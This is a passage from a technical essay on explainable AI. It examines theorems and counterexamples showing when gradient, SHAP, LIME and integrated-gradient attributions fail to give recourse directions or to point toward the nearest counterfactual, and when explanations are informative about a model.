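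Their Theorem 3 shows that, for any positive δ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem assumes that utility depends only on the scores before and after the move, that some change of score satisfies the user but leaving the score alone does not, and that there is enough room to move along a line.

A model with one feature shows why no continuous attribution can give the direction for every model. Let f = 1 - x², so that the model refuses everybody between -1 and 1, and suppose applicants can move by up to 1.2. Refused applicants below -0.2 can reach approval only by moving left, and those above 0.2 only by moving right. The attribution must therefore be negative for the first group and positive for the second, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point gets no direction from the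 attribution, even though moving either way could lead to approval.

If applicants could move by only 0.9, those in the middle would have no options, so the attribution could pass through zero there without failing anyone. For each δ, the theorem uses a model that is flat in the middle, has a different score on both sides, and is the right width to cause a conflict. It does not imply that every curved model causes a conflict for every δ.

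Bilodeau and colleagues say this failure occurs near the decision boundary, where the direction of recourse should switch. But in this example the direction switches at x = 0, where a refused applicant is furthest from the boundary.

### Counterexamples for four methods

SmoothGrad is always continuous, so there must be models for which it is not recourse sensitive. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of f = x² with a user who wants a higher score. SmoothGrad gives 2x, which points the right way everywhere except at x = 0, where it is zero even though moving in either direction would raise the score.

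Integrated gradients does worse on f = e^(-x²), where the user wants to reduce the score by some factor. With the background at zero, its attribution is f(x) - 1, which is negative and so points left for every x except zero. This is right for users with a negative x, but users with x above δ can lower their scores only by moving right. With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score minus the background's score, so its sign shows only that the score is below the background's.

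For SHAP and LIME, the counterexamples are passport-style pictures. The model accepts a picture if the person and the background of the photograph differ enough in brightness:

f = (average pixel of the person - average pixel of the background)²

The threshold is 5,961, or a difference of about 77. In one rejected picture, the gradient methods and LIME with its default patches gave directions that would increase the contrast. SHAP did not, nor did LIME when the person and the background were each a single patch.

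In another case, every method failed to give the direction. The gradient methods and default LIME gave zero for every pixel. SHAP gave all pixels the same tiny negative value, and LIME with two patches gave them all the same large positive one. Neither value helps, because changing every pixel's brightness by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged. A zero gradient means that the person and the background are equally bright, so the user could darken either one, as in the middle of the one-dimensional example.

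(Fokkema and colleagues treat integrated gradients as identical to the gradient in this example, but their calculation drops the factor x_i - m_i. They use a black picture as the background, so the missing factor is each pixel's brightness. It cannot be negative, so the signs stay the same.)

### Where the nearest counterfactual jumps

If the model refuses everybody inside a circle, the shortest way out is straight away from the centre. Two applicants on opposite sides of the centre get opposite directions, however close they are to each other. At the centre, the boundary is equally far away in every direction, and the explanation changes abruptly there whichever direction we choose. The same abrupt change occurs along part of the longer axis of the ellipse with two nearest boundary points.

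The direction to the nearest counterfactual can jump without reversing. The earlier lender gives an extra reduction in risk when x2 is below 2.5, so the score is the smaller of 2x1 + x2 - 8 and 2x1 + 5x2 - 18. For an applicant at (5, 5), the nearest counterfactual is in the direction (-2, -1). For one at (5, 4.9), it is in the direction (-2, -5), about 42 degrees away. The gradient is (2, 1) at both points, so the reversed gradient is exactly right for the first applicant and wrong for the second.

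A continuous attribution can still help these two applicants. Lowering the features in the ratio 2 to 1 gets both of them approved if they can move far enough. The direction to the nearest counterfactual can therefore jump even in a model where useful directions can vary continuously, so attributions fail to point toward the nearest counterfactual more often than they fail to provide recourse.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual is continuous if the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every refused applicant then has exactly one nearest approved point, which moves continuously as the applicant's input changes. Whether the condition holds can depend on which way the user wants to go. In the circle example, the direction is continuous for someone outside who wants to get in, but not for someone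 inside who wants to get out.

The nearest Euclidean counterfactual can be continuous for users on both sides of the decision boundary only if both sets are convex. If the features have no limits, two convex sets can divide the whole space only along a hyperplane, so the boundary must be flat. In that case, the reversed gradient of a linear score gives the direction to the counterfactual exactly.

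A further theorem covers utilities that depend on the user's starting point, such as doubling one's score. If the set of satisfactory inputs changes continuously with the starting point, the nearest counterfactual also changes continuously wherever it is unique.

For users who can change only one feature at a time, Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition. It must be possible to assign each user who needs a change one feature and one direction that work for her, so that groups with different assignments never touch each other or the group assigned no change. The model that refuses everybody between -1 and 1 fails this condition because of the overlap in the middle. The original loan score meets it, since lowering x1 works for everyone whom any single change of limited size can help.

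### What an explanation reveals about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond its prediction. They represent everything the user already knows as a class of possible models. The prediction at x rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it makes the remaining class less complex, not merely smaller.

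They measure complexity by how well a class can fit random labels. For n random inputs x_i and labels σ_i that are each +1 or -1 with equal probability, the Rademacher complexity of a class F is

R_n(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i g(x_i) ]

A class of functions that can fit any labels has high complexity, and a class with a single function has zero complexity. The gradient is informative if the user knows that the model is linear, because the prediction and the gradient then determine the model completely. It is uninformative if she knows only that the model is differentiable, because any function that fits the random labels can be bent in a tiny region around x to have the required gradient without changing its value at any of the n inputs. The gradient is also uninformative for models that are linear apart from tiny, steep ripples.

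The gradient becomes informative again if the user knows limits on its size and on how fast it changes. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee, alongside the explanation, that the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate within a stated radius. The same guarantee would make it possible to apply the bound of Wang and colleagues.

SHAP's contributions depend on the model's behaviour far from x. They are informative about decision trees of limited depth, given enough random inputs, but not about trees of unlimited depth. They are also uninformative about sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, although SHAP recovers each feature's function in these sums up to a constant. Günther and colleagues also give an example in which all the data lie on the line x1 = x2. SHAP evaluates the model off this line as well, so changes to the model off the line can alter the contributions without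 affecting any prediction on the data.

A provably nearest counterfactual is informative even about continuous functions and deep trees, because it guarantees that no input closer to x has a different prediction. An arbitrary input with a different prediction is uninformative about these classes. The usual searches don't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest, but exact solvers exist for tree ensembles and some ReLU networks, so Günther and colleagues' claim that practical methods never provide this guarantee is too strong.

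The guarantee comes from the distance to the counterfactual, not its direction. Suppose we tell the user only that the nearest counterfactual lies in the direction (-2, -1). A differentiable model can fit any set of random labels and still have a small region of the other class right next to x in that direction, so this information does not reduce the complexity. By this standard, a method that gave the exact direction but not the distance would be as uninformative about an arbitrary differentiable model as the gradient is.

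Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has limits. It detects whether an explanation carries information but not how much, so an explanation can count as informative even if it reduces complexity too little to matter. It does not consider how people use explanations. Its negative results assume a user who knows almost nothing about the model, and they are not backed by experiments. Training produces a much narrower class of functions than the class of all differentiable functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues' results on tabular data suggest that a gradient can be useful for trained networks. Günther and colleagues still doubt that current explanations are suitable for audits, because such explanations are uninformative unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation changes only slowly near the input.

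### Ways around the theorems

Restricting the model is the most reliable response, but it also gives up the most. Fokkema and colleagues consider linear models too limited to be workable in general, since adding one squared feature can bring the conflict back. They suggest explaining the model in terms of more abstract features in which it is linear. For a linear classifier on top of an embedding, the reversed weights then give the direction to the nearest counterfactual exactly and continuously. However, distance is measured in the embedding, so the user still has to translate the step into something she can do. Training a 1-Lipschitz network does not avoid the problem, because even if its score equals the distance to the boundary, its gradient jumps wherever two boundary points are equally near.

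Another reply is to return several directions. An applicant at x = 0 in the one-dimensional example could learn that she can move either left or right, and no attribution would have to pass through zero. Some sudden changes remain. When an applicant moves from -0.21 to -0.19, the option on the right comes within reach and her list grows from one direction to two. But the option she already had stays on the list, which is most of what we want from continuity. A list of directions is no longer one number per feature, so it cannot be the negative of a feature attribution in the original sense.

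The remaining option is to accept the jumps. Fokkema and colleagues give recourse priority over continuity where the two conflict. The points with more than one nearest counterfactual matter even though their total volume is zero, because applicants near any of them could find someone similar with very different advice. In extreme cases, this could include every applicant. Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. If two routes are equally short under a lender's model, a sudden change between them accurately describes the model, although two similar applicants may reasonably object to being sent in opposite directions.

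### Which versions of the identity survive

For a linear score and Euclidean distance, the reversed gradient still points toward the nearest counterfactual. Neither theorem rules this out, because the approved set is convex and the class of linear models is too small for the construction of Bilodeau and colleagues. For SHAP or integrated gradients with a background fixed in advance, no similar result holds in general for rich classes of models, because the contributions do not determine even the sign of a feature's local effect.

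The gradient still gives the approximate direction to the nearest counterfactual when the input is close enough to a smooth boundary that the gradient's direction changes little between the two. Neither theorem contradicts this, but the user needs to know that the condition holds, and she can't determine this from the gradient at a single point.

We can also make the identity true for every model by defining the attribution as x - x', where x' is a nearest counterfactual. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem then applies in full, so this attribution must be discontinuous for some models. We also have to find x' before we can compute the attribution, which then adds no information.
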